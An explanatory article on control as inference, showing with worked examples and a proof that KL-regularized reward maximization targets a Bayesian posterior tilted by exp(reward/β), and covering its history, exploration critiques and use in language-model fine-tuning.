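# Control as inference: conditioning on optimality and KL-regularized reward maximization

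## Policies, rewards and Bayesian updating

Control as inference is an approach in machine learning and control theory that treats choosing actions as statistical inference. In reinforcement learning, the more familiar approach, an engineer assigns numerical rewards to what a system does and adjusts the system until its rewards are high. In control as inference, the engineer starts with a probabilistic model of behaviour, assumes that the behaviour went well, and computes how probable each action is given that assumption. *Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference* (Levine, 2018) reviews earlier versions of the idea, including the Kalman duality, maximum entropy reinforcement learning and KL-divergence control, and finds that they share the same basic framework and objective.

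The idea is relevant to how developers fine-tune language models. They commonly train a model to produce text that scores highly, with a penalty that grows as its output probabilities move away from their starting values. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, argue that this amounts to updating a prior on evidence. So one can improve a probabilistic model's behaviour either by conditioning it on success or by training it to score highly while staying close to its original probabilities. The question is whether the two methods give the same behaviour.

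### Policies and language models

A policy is a probability distribution over actions or outputs, given the situation. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) uses a thermostat as the simplest case. The situation is the room's temperature, and the actions are "heater on" and "heater off". One possible policy always switches the heater on below 70°F, so it assigns all the probability to a single action in each situation. Another might, at 68°F, switch the heater on with probability 0.8 and leave it off with probability 0.2. A policy specifies only these probabilities, not the mechanism that produces the action.

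A language model is also a policy, and its outputs are texts. It builds them from tokens, which are words or pieces of words, using a vocabulary of roughly ten thousand to a hundred thousand tokens. Given the text so far, the model assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The probability of a whole text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. Suppose a model gives "the" a probability of 0.2 as the first word, "cat" a probability of 0.1 after "the", and an end marker a probability of 0.5 after "the cat". The complete text "the cat" then has probability 0.2 × 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.01. If generation always stops eventually, the probabilities of all finite texts add up to one, as Aboulalaâ (2026) notes in *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models*. For most purposes, one can therefore treat the model as a distribution over whole texts, with a separate distribution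 for each prompt.

Before fine-tuning, the model's probabilities come from a large body of writing. They reflect how often people write such passages, so a text with high probability is typical, but not necessarily correct. To favour correct, polite or useful texts, developers need another signal.

### Reward and return

That signal is the reward, a number r assigned to an output or to a course of events. In the thermostat example, the reward is 1 for each moment when the room is within two degrees of its target and 0 otherwise. The return is the sum of the rewards over time, so if the room is in range for seven moments out of ten, the return is 7. Many applications also discount later rewards, so that a reward received soon counts more than the same reward received much later.

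Returns depend on the environment as well as the policy. For example, someone may open a window while the heater is on. The probability of a whole course of events is therefore the product of the probabilities of the policy's choices and the world's responses. This complication usually doesn't arise with language models. In the standard set-up that Lambert describes, the prompt is the situation, the complete reply is one action, and the whole reply receives one reward. The reward may come from a second model trained on human preferences, or from a program that checks whether an answer is right.

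In its plainest form, reinforcement learning looks for the policy with the highest expected reward, which is the average reward weighted by how often the policy produces each output. Korbak and colleagues point out that if one text has a higher reward than all others, the best policy for a language model is to produce that text every time. This happens even when the reward captures human preferences perfectly, so better reward data would not help. Developers who want varied, fluent text have to include those qualities in the objective.

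### Bayes' rule

Bayes' rule gives another way to change a distribution. It starts with a prior, the probabilities before some evidence arrives, and a likelihood, the probability of that evidence under each possibility. Multiplying the two and rescaling so that the results add up to one gives the posterior:

posterior = prior × likelihood ÷ (the sum of prior × likelihood over all possibilities)

Suppose that 20% of the programs a model writes are correct, and that a test passes 90% of correct programs and 30% of faulty ones. If a new program passes, the correct case has weight 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.18 and the faulty case has weight 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.24, so the probability that the program is correct is 0.18 ÷ 0.42, or about 0.43. Passing the test more than doubles this probability, but the program is still more likely to be faulty.

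When evidence excludes some possibilities outright, Bayesian updating sets their probabilities to zero and rescales the rest (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Bayesian Epistemology*). *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (Dymetman, 2026) gives an example of a model with five possible outputs, whose probabilities are 0.10, 0.22, 0.18, 0.25 and 0.25. Only the first three outputs are valid. Conditioning on validity removes the last two and divides the others by their total, 0.50, which gives 0.20, 0.44 and 0.36. The second output remains 2.2 times as likely as the first.

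Philosophers usually apply Bayesian updating to a person's degrees of belief, but here it applies to a model's output probabilities. The prior is the reference model π0, the output distribution before the reward is taken into account. The evidence is an imagined event, "this was optimal", which we condition on as if it had happened.

### KL divergence

Training without straying far requires a measure of how far a model has strayed. The usual choice is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence, which takes two distributions p and q:

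KL(p, q) = the average of log(p/q), with outputs drawn from p

The KL divergence is zero when the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise. With natural logarithms, let p be a fair coin and q a coin that lands heads with probability 0.9. Then KL(p, q) = 0.5 × log(0.5/0.9) + 0.5 × log(0.5/0.1), which is about 0.51. With the coins exchanged, KL(q, p) = 0.9 × log(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 × log(0.1/0.5), or about 0.37. The order matters because the first distribution sets the weights in the average. The ratio between the two coins' probabilities is largest for tails, which has weight 0.5 when the fair coin comes first and only 0.1 when the biased coin does. Because of this asymmetry, the KL divergence is not a true distance, though people in the field often call it "KL distance".

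The difference between the two orders of the KL divergence can be infinite. In Dymetman's example, conditioning on validity doubles the probability of each valid output, so the KL divergence of the conditioned distribution from the original is log 2, about 0.69. The divergence of the original from the conditioned distribution is infinite, because the original model puts half its probability on outputs that the conditioned distribution excludes. This second divergence is also infinite for any ordinary language model conditioned on validity, because such a model gives every text, including invalid text, a nonzero probability.

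The common fine-tuning recipe can now be written down. KL-regularized reward maximization means choosing the policy with the highest value of

expected reward − β × KL(policy, π0)

where β, the penalty strength, sets the price of departing from the reference model. A large β keeps the policy close to π0 and a small one leaves more room to pursue reward. In practice developers do not sum over all possible texts. They sample texts from the model in training, compute each text's log-probability under that model and under the reference model, and average the difference. Lambert calls this penalty the most popular form of regularization in training on human feedback as of 2026.

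KL divergence can also measure how well a policy fits a target distribution. Reverse KL is KL(policy, target), and forward KL is KL(target, policy). Forward KL averages over outputs from the target, so it is large when the target often produces outputs that the policy almost never does. Ordinary language-model training minimizes a forward KL, with the training text as the target. Reverse KL averages over the policy's outputs, so it is large when the policy produces outputs that are rare under the target, but it increases only a little when the policy leaves out part of what the target contains.

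This leads to a rule of thumb that forward KL is "mass-covering" and reverse KL is "mode-seeking", where a mode is a peak of the distribution. The rule applies when a policy cannot fit its target exactly, since an exact fit brings both divergences to zero. *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* adds that in KL-regularized training the penalty also helps determine the target, so the labels alone do not predict how varied the result will be.

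KL divergence has two uses here that are easy to confuse. As a penalty, it compares the policy with the reference model, where training starts, while as a measure of fit, it compares the policy with the target, where training is meant to end. Lambert also calls the penalty "reverse KL", because the policy is the first argument in both.

### What "the same behaviour" can mean

Conditioning on success and KL-regularized reward maximization both start with a reference model and a standard for good output. Whether they produce the same behaviour depends on what one compares.

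One way to compare the two methods is by their targets, the ideal distributions they define before any training. Conditioning on optimality targets the posterior given success, while KL-regularized reward maximization targets the policy with the highest penalized reward. Korbak and colleagues show that these targets coincide if the likelihood of success grows exponentially with reward, at a rate set by β.

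Two methods with the same target may still reach different distributions in practice if they approximate it differently. A network with a fixed architecture can represent only some distributions, and the target may not be among them. Aboulalaâ notes that this is already generally the case in ordinary language-model training, where even the network's best parameter setting only approximates the true distribution of text. Training may also stop early, or never sample the outputs that matter. Korbak and colleagues therefore separate choosing a target from approximating it, since either can go wrong while the other goes well.

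We can't infer from equal output distributions that two systems work in the same way. Suppose we add a filter to the five-output model that discards each invalid output and draws another. The filtered system produces the conditioned distribution exactly, using two draws on average for each output it keeps, and the model's parameters never change. A fine-tuned network with different parameters might match those output probabilities very closely in a single draw. Someone who saw only the outputs could hardly tell the two systems apart, even though the filtered system explicitly checks validity and the fine-tuned network may not.

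### Three answers

A small example illustrates most of the argument. A model has three possible answers to a question, and a designer has assigned a reward to each.

| Answer | Reference probability | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 0 |
| B | 0.3 | 1 |
| C | 0.1 | 2 |

The reference model's most likely answer has the lowest reward, and the model's expected reward is 0.3 × 1 + 0.1 × 2 = 0.5. With β = 1, a policy identical to the reference model has no penalty and scores 0.5. A policy that always gives answer C has an expected reward of 2, but its KL divergence from the reference model is log(1/0.1), about 2.30, so it scores about −0.30. A policy that gives each answer a probability of one third scores higher than both, at about 0.76, because its expected reward is 1 and its penalty is about 0.24. The best policy at this penalty strength must therefore lie between the reference model and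 always answering C.

The table lists rewards, but conditioning on success with Bayes' rule requires the probability of success given each answer. The designer might count only C as a success, count both B and C, or assign each answer a probability of success that increases with its reward.

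## Treating optimality as something observed

Control as inference gives each answer a probability of success that rises exponentially with its reward. It also applies to decisions made over time, where a policy acts, the environment responds, and a reward arrives at every step.

### From rewards to probabilities

Levine gives each time step t its own optimality variable O_t, which is 1 if the step was optimal and 0 if it was not. Its probability depends on the situation at that step, or state, s_t and on the action a_t:

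p(O_t = 1 | s_t, a_t) = exp(r(s_t, a_t))

A probability can't exceed one, so the rewards must be zero or negative. If rewards have an upper limit, the designer can meet this condition by subtracting the highest possible reward from each one. For the three answers, the rewards 0, 1 and 2 become −2, −1 and 0, and the probabilities of success become 0.14, 0.37 and 1. Multiplying these by the reference probabilities and rescaling gives a posterior of about 0.28 for A, 0.38 for B and 0.34 for C. The subtraction does not affect this result, because it shrinks every weight by the same factor. For this reason, in many papers the probability is given only as proportional to exp(reward).

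The exponential turns a sum of rewards into a product of probabilities. So if each optimality variable depends only on its own step, the probability that every step was optimal is exp(return). For example, two steps with rewards −1 and −2 are optimal with probabilities 0.37 and 0.14, and both are optimal with probability 0.05, which is exp(−3). Trajectories with the same return are therefore equally likely to count as optimal, however the rewards are spread over time. Apart from the choice of scale, the exponential is the only continuous function with this property. A likelihood proportional to the reward itself, as in reward-weighted regression, does not have it.

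A trajectory is a complete sequence of states and actions. Bayes' rule gives its probability once we assume that every step was optimal:

p(trajectory | all steps optimal) ∝ p(trajectory) × exp(return)

In a deterministic environment, each action has exactly one outcome in each state. The environment therefore contributes a factor of one to every feasible trajectory and zero to every other. From a given starting state, the posterior is the product of the reference model's action probabilities π0(a_t | s_t), multiplied by exp(return) and rescaled. If two trajectories are equally likely under π0, and one has a return higher by one unit, it is about 2.7 times as likely in the posterior. (In a random environment, conditioning also changes the probabilities of the environment's own responses, a complication that a later section takes up.)

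Levine starts from a reference model that gives all actions equal probability. This loses no generality, because adding log π0(a | s) to the reward has the same effect as starting from a non-uniform π0.

### Working backwards from the end

With ten actions per step and twenty steps, there are 10^20 possible trajectories, far too many to list. We can avoid listing them by calculating backward from the last step. Let z(s) be the probability that all remaining steps are optimal when the system starts in state s and acts according to the reference model π0. At the last step, z(s) is the average of exp(r(s, a)) over actions drawn from π0. At an earlier step, action a leads to a next state s′, so the probability that this step and all later steps are optimal is exp(r(s, a)) × z(s′). Averaging this over actions drawn from π0 gives z(s), and we repeat the calculation for the step before.

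Taking logarithms gives quantities on the same scale as the rewards. Write V(s) for log z(s), and Q(s, a) for the log-probability of success after taking action a in state s:

Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + V(s′)

V(s) = log Σ_a π0(a | s) exp Q(s, a)

Dynamic programming, the standard method for finding the best sequence of actions, uses the same first equation but replaces the second with V(s) = max_a Q(s, a). That is why V and Q are called soft value functions here. The soft value of a state lies between the average of Q under π0 and the maximum of Q. If one action is far better than the rest, V(s) is close to that action's Q plus the logarithm of its reference probability. A good action therefore adds less to the value of a state if π0 rarely takes it.

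The posterior policy follows from Bayes' rule:

π(a | s) = π0(a | s) × exp(Q(s, a) − V(s))

This formula does not depend on earlier steps because, once the current state is known, their optimality gives no further information about which action to take.

### Two corridors

Suppose a delivery robot chooses between two corridors and then between two doors. The short corridor has a reward of −0.5 and the long one has a reward of −1. At the end of the short corridor, one door opens onto the destination and the other leads to a detour with a reward of −4. At the end of the long corridor, both doors open onto the destination and have a reward of 0. Under the reference model, the robot makes each choice at random.

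| Trajectory | Return | Reference probability | exp(return) | Posterior probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short corridor, direct door | −0.5 | 0.25 | 0.607 | 0.448 |
| Short corridor, detour | −4.5 | 0.25 | 0.011 | 0.008 |
| Long corridor, first door | −1 | 0.25 | 0.368 | 0.272 |
| Long corridor, second door | −1 | 0.25 | 0.368 | 0.272 |

The backward calculation gives the same result. At the end of the short corridor, V = log(0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × exp(−4)), or about −0.675. At the end of the long one, V = 0. So at the start, Q is −0.5 − 0.675 = −1.175 for the short corridor and −1 for the long one. The posterior policy takes the short corridor with probability 0.456 and, once there, chooses the direct door with probability 0.982. Multiplying the two gives the 0.448 in the table.

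With the ordinary maximum, both corridors end in states worth 0. The short corridor is worth −0.5 and the long one −1, so the robot always takes the short corridor and the direct door. The posterior policy slightly prefers the long corridor, even though the most likely trajectory runs through the short one. This is because a robot in the short corridor has to deviate far from the reference model's random choice of door to avoid the detour, while no door in the long corridor leads to a detour. The expected return is −1.75 for the reference model, about −0.80 for the posterior policy and −0.5 for the maximizer.

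### Where the idea came from

The logarithm that turns z into V is much older than reinforcement learning. Kappen (2008), in *A linear theory for control of non-linear stochastic systems*, credits the transform to Schrödinger and its first use in control theory to Fleming. The best-known early link between control and inference is for systems with linear dynamics and quadratic costs, where the controller's value function is the logarithm of a quantity computed when estimating a system's past states from noisy measurements. *What is value—accumulated reward or evidence?* describes another approach, in which Cooper and Shachter replaced reward with an auxiliary random variable and conditioned on the desired observations.

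Kappen's paper, first published in 2005, is about steering an object through random noise. The cost depends on the object's path, where it ends up, and the square of the force applied. The equation for the best control is normally nonlinear and very hard to solve in many dimensions. Kappen showed that the logarithmic transform makes it linear, provided that the noise and control cost are matched so that control has a high cost in directions with little noise. One can then estimate the best control by simulating the object with no control, weighting each run by exp(−cost/λ), and averaging the initial random pushes with those weights. The constant λ acts as a temperature.

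In one of his examples, a particle moves towards a barrier with two narrow slits. The best controller picks a slit at once if there is no noise, but with noise it first steers towards the middle, because chance may carry the particle to either slit without control effort. It commits to one only when little time remains. Roboticists took up the method, and *Advancing Frontiers of Path Integral Theory for Stochastic Optimal Control* (2025) lists applications to robot learning and a version that replans continually as the system moves.

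Todorov's *Linearly-solvable Markov decision problems* reached a similar result for systems with separate states, such as positions on a grid. The controller directly chooses the probabilities of moving from each state to the next. Its total cost is the sum of a cost for each state it visits and the KL divergence of its chosen probabilities from the system's uncontrolled ones. With these costs, the equation for z becomes linear, and the best probability of moving to a next state is the uncontrolled probability times that state's z, rescaled so that the probabilities sum to 1. *Efficient computation of optimal actions* (Todorov, 2009) calls z the "desirability" of a state and gives a one-step example in which a fair coin costs 1 if it lands heads and nothing if it lands tails. The best controller biases the coin so that heads comes up with probability 0.27. It could rule out heads, but the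 added KL cost would outweigh the saving. Todorov also notes that a state is worth more when several routes lead from it to the goal, as with the long corridor above.

Todorov found the resemblance to inference in the step-by-step equation, while *Optimal control as a graphical model inference problem* (Kappen, Gómez and Opper, 2009) found it in the objective by writing the total cost of a controlled trajectory as a single KL divergence. The best controller is then the uncontrolled distribution over trajectories multiplied by exp(−cost) and rescaled, which has the form of a posterior. Standard approximation methods for inference can therefore also handle control problems that are too large to solve exactly. Kappen's earlier problem is the special case with continuous time and Gaussian noise. Many control problems can't be written this way, however, because their control costs are not KL divergences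 from any uncontrolled process.

Toussaint and Storkey's 2006 method allows the reward to be any function of state and action. Kappen and colleagues compare it with the KL method. Toussaint and Storkey infer which trajectories would succeed under the current policy, use the answer to improve the policy, and repeat until it stops changing. The KL method needs only one backward pass, but it accepts a narrower class of cost functions. *On Stochastic Optimal Control and Reinforcement Learning by Approximate Inference* (Rawlik, Toussaint and Vijayakumar, 2013) later showed that repeated KL minimizations converge to the exact solution of the control problem. The corridor example illustrates how repetition can lead to the exact solution. If each posterior becomes the reference model for the next round, every round multiplies a trajectory's weight by exp(return) again. After ten rounds, the robot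 takes the short corridor about 98.7% of the time.

Ziebart's maximum-entropy work, as Levine presents it, does not use the optimality variable. It weights each state-action pair directly by exp(reward) and computes the same distribution over trajectories. It is called maximum-entropy because, in a deterministic environment, this distribution maximizes expected reward plus the entropy of the policy, a measure of how evenly the policy spreads its probability. Levine's 2018 tutorial put these lines of work into the common notation used above and connected them to methods for training neural networks.

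### Whether anyone observes optimality

In ordinary Bayesian updating, the evidence is something that happened. In the earlier example of a program that passes a test, someone can measure how often correct and faulty programs pass. With optimality, the designer stipulates, rather than measures, that a reward of −1 counts as optimal with probability exp(−1), and then stipulates that the event occurred. Levine concedes that this choice of probability may seem "peculiar and arbitrary" at first, and justifies it by the natural posterior it produces. Ziebart's version has no such event and gives identical answers, so the optimality variable is a notational convenience.

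A designer can build a process in which the event really happens. Kappen describes simulated particles that vanish at random, at a rate set by the cost of their location. The same scheme works for the robot if every step ends the run with probability 1 − exp(reward). Of 10,000 runs of the reference model, about 1,516 would survive through the short corridor and direct door, 28 through the detour, and 920 through each door of the long corridor. The surviving runs have exactly the posterior probabilities in the table. Conditioning on survival is ordinary conditioning, but the designer still chose the survival rates.

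Sometimes the evidence can be a plain fact. Kappen and colleagues plan how to move a tower of four blocks to a new position by fixing the first and last arrangements of the blocks and inferring the moves in between. Success can be defined without the exponential of a reward, because anyone could check whether the tower ended up in the right place. The exponential becomes necessary when outcomes are better or worse by degrees.

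The posterior probability of 0.448 in the table, for the plan of taking the short corridor and the direct door, is that plan's share of the runs that pass an invented test. It is easy to misread as a 45% degree of belief that the plan is best, but the plan is certainly best, since everything about the corridors is known.

### What fixes the scale of the reward

The formula exp(reward) depends on the units of the reward. Scoring the robot in tenths of a point would multiply every reward by ten and change the posterior drastically, though the robot's task would be the same. The usual remedy is to write exp(r/β), where β acts as a temperature. Levine points out that this adds no generality, because one can always absorb 1/β into the reward, but it makes the choice visible. The soft value becomes

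V(s) = β log Σ_a π0(a | s) exp(Q(s, a)/β)

As β approaches zero, V(s) approaches the ordinary maximum. The robot is more likely to take the long corridor when β is above about 0.73, and the short one when β is below that. At β = 0.1, it takes the short corridor with probability 0.987.

Kappen and colleagues give an example with two hunters on a small grid. Either hunter can catch a hare alone, but catching a stag takes both of them and is worth five times as much. With the same rewards, each hunter goes for a hare at a temperature of 10, and they cooperate to catch the stag at 0.1. Todorov uses a low temperature to find shortest paths. On a map of 190,914 internet routers, he set the cost of each step to 40 so that travel costs dominated the KL cost. Rounding the results down gave every path length exactly, and the method was about five times faster than dynamic programming.

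In Kappen's physical systems, the designer can't choose the temperature freely, because it equals the noise strength multiplied by the control cost, and the problem fixes both. In other settings, someone has to choose it. *Linear reinforcement learning in planning, grid fields, and cognitive control*, which models the brain with the same mathematics, treats the temperature as the penalty, in units of reward, for departing from default behaviour. Bayes' rule can't supply this number, because it applies only after someone has specified a likelihood.

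Subtracting a constant from every reward to keep the probabilities of optimality below one doesn't change the relative probabilities of trajectories if they all have the same number of steps. If their lengths can differ, subtracting 1 from each step's reward makes a ten-step trajectory exp(5) times less likely relative to a five-step one.

### When the environment is unknown

So far the rewards have been known, but in reinforcement learning the system usually has to discover them. O'Donoghue, Osband and Ionescu (2020), in *Making Sense of Reinforcement Learning and Probabilistic Inference*, argue that control as inference goes wrong here. They criticize the common practice of estimating each action's average reward from experience and putting the estimate into the exponential. An estimate of 0 might mean that the reward is certainly 0, or that it is equally likely to be 2 or −2. The exponential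 has the same value in both cases, although the system has something to learn only in the second.

The example has N actions and a single step per round. The first action gives a reward of 1. The second gives either 2 every time or −2 every time, with equal probability. All the others give slightly less than 1. Over many rounds, the best strategy is to try the second action once, then keep choosing it if the reward is 2 and switch to the first action if it is −2. Regret is the total reward lost compared with knowing the second action's reward from the start. The best strategy has an expected regret of 1.5, because half the time the first try gives −2 instead of 1, a loss of 3.

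Soft Q-learning, a standard algorithm based on soft values, works from an average reward of 0 for the second action and about 1 for each of the others. With 100 actions, it picks the second action about once in 270 rounds at a temperature of 1, and about once in 2.2 million at a temperature of 0.1. O'Donoghue and colleagues find that its regret grows in proportion to the number of actions even at the best temperature.

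Thompson sampling, a method from 1933, handles the problem well. It samples an environment from the current posterior, acts optimally for that environment, and updates on the result. It picks the risky action half the time until it learns which environment it is in, and its expected regret is 2.

O'Donoghue and colleagues propose a fix called K-learning, which averages the exponential of the reward over the reward's possible values, whereas soft Q-learning takes the exponential of the average reward. At a temperature of 1, this raises the second action's weight from exp(0) = 1 to the average of exp(2) and exp(−2), about 3.8, which exceeds the first action's 2.7. At a temperature of 0.1, the high outcome accounts for nearly all of the average, and with 100 actions K-learning would choose the uncertain one about 99% of the time. In practice, the algorithm adds a bonus to actions it has seldom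 tried and adjusts the temperature on a schedule. Its regret in the example is at most 2.2.

The objection doesn't affect the algebra of the trajectory posterior, and it matters little when the environment is known or easy to explore. O'Donoghue and colleagues say that algorithms in this family perform very well when exploration is not the bottleneck. Their evidence is strong for problems designed to make exploration hard. In one of these, DeepSea, the only worthwhile reward is in the far corner of a grid, and a system reaches it only by making the same move at every step, with a small penalty each time. K-learning and Thompson sampling scaled well as the grid grew, but soft Q-learning did not, both with tables and with small neural networks.

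*Probabilistic Inference in Reinforcement Learning Done Right* (Tarbouriech, Lattimore and O'Donoghue, 2023) replaces the stipulated variable with an event that is either true or false of the environment. An action in a given state counts as optimal if the best policy would reach that state and take that action there. The system doesn't know the best policy, but it can hold a degree of belief about it and update that belief on ordinary evidence.

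Their example of a chain of states shows why the clause about reaching the state matters. Each move to the right carries a small penalty, and the last state gives a reward of 1 or −1 with equal probability. The system can leave the chain at any point without penalty, so the optimal plan is either to leave at once or to go all the way. At every state, moving right has a 50% chance of being the best action. A system that acts on these probabilities separately at each state can leave partway along, which is never optimal, and on a chain of 20 states it reaches the end about once in 524,000 attempts. Soft Q-learning does the same. A system that also takes into account that it has already moved right once infers that the end is worth reaching, because that move could not otherwise have been optimal. It therefore keeps going, and needs two attempts on average to reach the end.

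Computing these beliefs exactly is infeasible in most problems, so Tarbouriech and colleagues approximate them with an algorithm called VAPOR. It sets a separate temperature for each state-action pair, depending on the uncertainty about that pair. K-learning is roughly the special case in which all the temperatures are equal. Tarbouriech and colleagues also prove that the average behaviour of Thompson sampling matches the exact beliefs. On 57 Atari games, a simplified version of VAPOR reached the peak score of a standard agent with about half as much play. That agent was their own baseline, so the result supports the method but doesn't show how it compares with the best alternatives.

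With a fixed temperature, the posterior built from exp(r/β) stays random however much the system learns. At β = 1, the robot still takes the long corridor more than half the time, even with a complete map of the building. Under the definition of Tarbouriech and colleagues, the randomness comes only from ignorance of the environment, so once the system knows the environment, the best action has probability one and conditioning on optimality gives a maximizer.

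## Why KL-regularized reward maximization targets a posterior

Conditioning on optimality multiplies the reference model's probabilities by exp(r/β) and renormalizes them. Maximizing reward with a KL penalty for moving away from the reference model has the same distribution as its optimal policy, even though this objective doesn't condition on any event. The proof is short and holds for any reward that is bounded above.

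### The proof

Fix a prompt and let x stand for a complete reply. The tilted distribution is

π*(x) = π0(x) × exp(r(x)/β) ÷ Z

where Z is the sum of π0(x) × exp(r(x)/β) over all replies. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives the reward in terms of the two distributions:

r(x) = β log(π*(x)/π0(x)) + β log Z

The training objective J is an average over replies drawn from the policy π:

J(π) = E[r] − β KL(π, π0) = average of [r(x) − β log(π(x)/π0(x))]

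When we substitute the expression for r(x), the log π0(x) terms cancel:

J(π) = average of [β log Z + β log π*(x) − β log π(x)]

The term β log Z is the same for every reply, and the average of log π(x) − log π*(x) is by definition a KL divergence. Therefore

J(π) = β log Z − β KL(π, π*)

Only the last term depends on the policy. Since log t is at most t − 1, with equality only at t = 1, setting t = π*(x)/π(x) and averaging over π shows that KL(π, π*) is never negative and is zero only if the two distributions are identical. The tilted distribution is therefore the unique best policy, and its score is β log Z.

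*Noise-Space Reward Alignment for Few-Step Generative Models* (2026) requires Z to be positive and finite, and the averages and divergences to be finite. An upper limit on the reward keeps Z finite. Without one, there may be no best policy. Suppose a model writes a reply of n tokens with probability 1/2^n, and the reward is 1 per token. At β = 1, each extra token adds 1 to the reward and only about 0.69 to the KL penalty, so a longer reply always scores higher.

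*Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP* (2026) credits Korbak and colleagues with this solution for language-model training, but traces the tilted distribution itself to information theory papers by Kullback and Khairat (1966) and Csiszár (1975).

### The three answers solved

In the earlier example, answers A, B and C had reference probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 and rewards of 0, 1 and 2. At β = 1, Z is 0.6 + 0.3 × 2.72 + 0.1 × 7.39 = 2.15, and the best policy is the posterior already calculated for these answers. The table also gives the best policy at other penalty strengths:

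| β | A | B | C | Expected reward | KL from π0 | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.57 | 0.31 | 0.12 | 0.55 | 0.002 | 0.52 |
| 1 | 0.28 | 0.38 | 0.34 | 1.06 | 0.30 | 0.77 |
| 0.5 | 0.07 | 0.27 | 0.66 | 1.59 | 1.06 | 1.06 |
| 0.1 | below 0.001 | below 0.001 | above 0.999 | 2.00 | 2.30 | 1.77 |

The identity also gives the score of every other policy. *How to post-train on a surrogate* (2026) expresses this as a regret, where a policy falls short of the best score by β times its KL divergence from the tilted distribution. At β = 1, the best score is 0.77. The reference model scores 0.5 because its divergence from the tilted distribution is 0.27. Always answering C scores −0.30 because its divergence is log(1/0.34), or 1.07. Giving each answer a probability of one third falls short by only 0.008.

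At β = 1, a policy that must always give the same answer does best by choosing B, which scores −0.20. B beats C, which has twice the reward, because B is the most probable answer in the tilted distribution. At β = 0.5, C is the most probable answer, and always choosing it scores 0.85, compared with 0.5 for the untouched model.

Each row of the table also gives the highest expected reward a policy can have without a larger KL divergence from the reference model. For example, no policy with a KL divergence of 0.30 or less can have an expected reward above 1.06, because it would then have a higher J than the optimum.

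### The evidence lower bound

The same result has a second derivation, which starts from the optimality variable. With 2 subtracted from each reward, as before, the probability that a reply drawn from the reference model is optimal is

p(O = 1) = 0.6 × 0.135 + 0.3 × 0.368 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.29

In Bayesian statistics, this overall probability of the observation is called the evidence. It is also the normalizing constant Z for the shifted rewards. We can sum it directly over three answers, but not over all possible texts.

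Variational inference avoids the sum by turning inference into optimization. One chooses a family of distributions that are easy to sample from, and looks for the member closest to the posterior. In their appendix, Korbak and colleagues multiply and divide each term of the sum by π(x), the probability that the policy in training gives the reply:

log p(O = 1) = log of the average, under π, of [p(O = 1 | x) × π0(x)/π(x)]

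The logarithm of an average is at least as large as the average of the logarithms, a fact known as Jensen's inequality. Moving the logarithm inside therefore gives a lower bound:

log p(O = 1) ≥ average of [log p(O = 1 | x) − log(π(x)/π0(x))]

Korbak and colleagues derive this with β = 1, where log p(O = 1 | x) is the reward and the right-hand side is J. For other values of β, the likelihood is exp(r/β) and the right-hand side is J/β. Statisticians call the right-hand side the evidence lower bound (ELBO). The gap between the two sides is KL(π, π*), so raising J is equivalent to fitting π to the posterior π*.

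In the example, log p(O = 1) is −1.23. The reference model gives a bound of −1.5, the equal-thirds policy gives −1.24, and the tilted distribution reaches −1.23 exactly. Because log Z stays constant during training, the developer can improve the fit without knowing its value.

At the start, the policy equals the reference model, so the penalty, which is the policy's divergence from the reference, is zero, and its divergence from the posterior is 0.27. At the optimum, the penalty has risen to 0.30 and the divergence from the posterior is zero.

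### Why the penalty prevents collapse

Korbak and colleagues use this result to explain why the objective includes a KL penalty. They cite studies of translation, summarization, story generation, video captioning, dialogue and code generation in which the collapse under plain reward maximization made output less fluent or less varied. Better exploration would not prevent the collapse, because a system that had tried every text equally often would still end up at the reward maximum.

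Folding the KL penalty into the reward gives each reply x an adjusted reward of r(x) + β log π0(x) − β log π(x). The adjustment favours replies that are likely under the reference model but rare under the current policy. At the start, the policy equals the reference model, so the adjusted rewards of A, B and C are 0, 1 and 2, and moving probability from A to C raises the score. As C becomes more common, its adjusted reward falls. At the β = 1 optimum, all three adjusted rewards are 0.77, so moving probability between replies can't raise the score. *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (Fan, 2026) derives the tilted distribution from this condition, using a Lagrange multiplier to keep the probabilities adding up to one.

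This protection depends on β. With any positive β, every reply that was possible under the reference model keeps some probability, but at β = 0.1 the best policy answers C more than 99.9% of the time. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that the KL term only opposes the pressure towards collapse from maximizing expected reward, and that it needs careful tuning. It proposes dividing each reward by the probability of the outcome, which leads to probabilities proportional to reward. The two accounts are mathematically consistent, because a posterior can be almost as concentrated as a policy that only maximizes reward if the assumed evidence is strong enough.

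Whether concentration is bad is also debatable. If a question has one correct answer, a designer may well want that answer every time. Korbak and colleagues reply that a full distribution lets a developer measure the model's uncertainty, and that the single most likely output is often poor. Methods that draw several answers and compare them can do better. These are good reasons to keep a distribution, but they don't show that it should be the tilted one. A designer who wants variety could also reward it directly.

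### Choosing a target and reaching it

Korbak and colleagues treat choosing a target and approximating it as separate steps, like modelling and inference in probabilistic programming. A developer can change the target without changing the method, for instance by excluding every text with a swear word while keeping the relative odds of the other texts the same. The developer can also keep the tilted distribution as the target and replace training with a sampling method. Korbak and colleagues also conclude that reinforcement learning is the wrong framework for fine-tuning language models, but that claim is not part of the proof.

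*Agentic Monte Carlo* (Hwang, Suri and colleagues, 2026) does the latter for agents built on proprietary models. It has no access to the model's parameters, so it leaves the model unchanged and runs many copies of the agent in parallel. A separately trained network estimates how much reward each copy will collect. At intervals, the method discards unpromising copies and duplicates promising ones. If the estimates are exact, the weighted collection of runs approaches the tilted distribution as the number of copies grows.

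The tests covered online shopping, simulated science experiments and a crafting game. The method consistently did better than prompting alone, and with enough computation at run time it also outperformed a standard reinforcement-learning method that updates the parameters. This is evidence that separating the target from the training method is useful in practice. It is weaker evidence about the distribution itself, because the experiments may keep only the best run instead of drawing one at random according to the weights. The network also predicts ordinary future reward, which is simpler to learn than the soft value the theory requires.

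### Recovering the reward from the policy

The formula for the tilted distribution also works in reverse. Given a reference model and the best policy for some unknown reward, one can compute the reward up to a constant:

r(x) = β log(π*(x)/π0(x)) + β log Z

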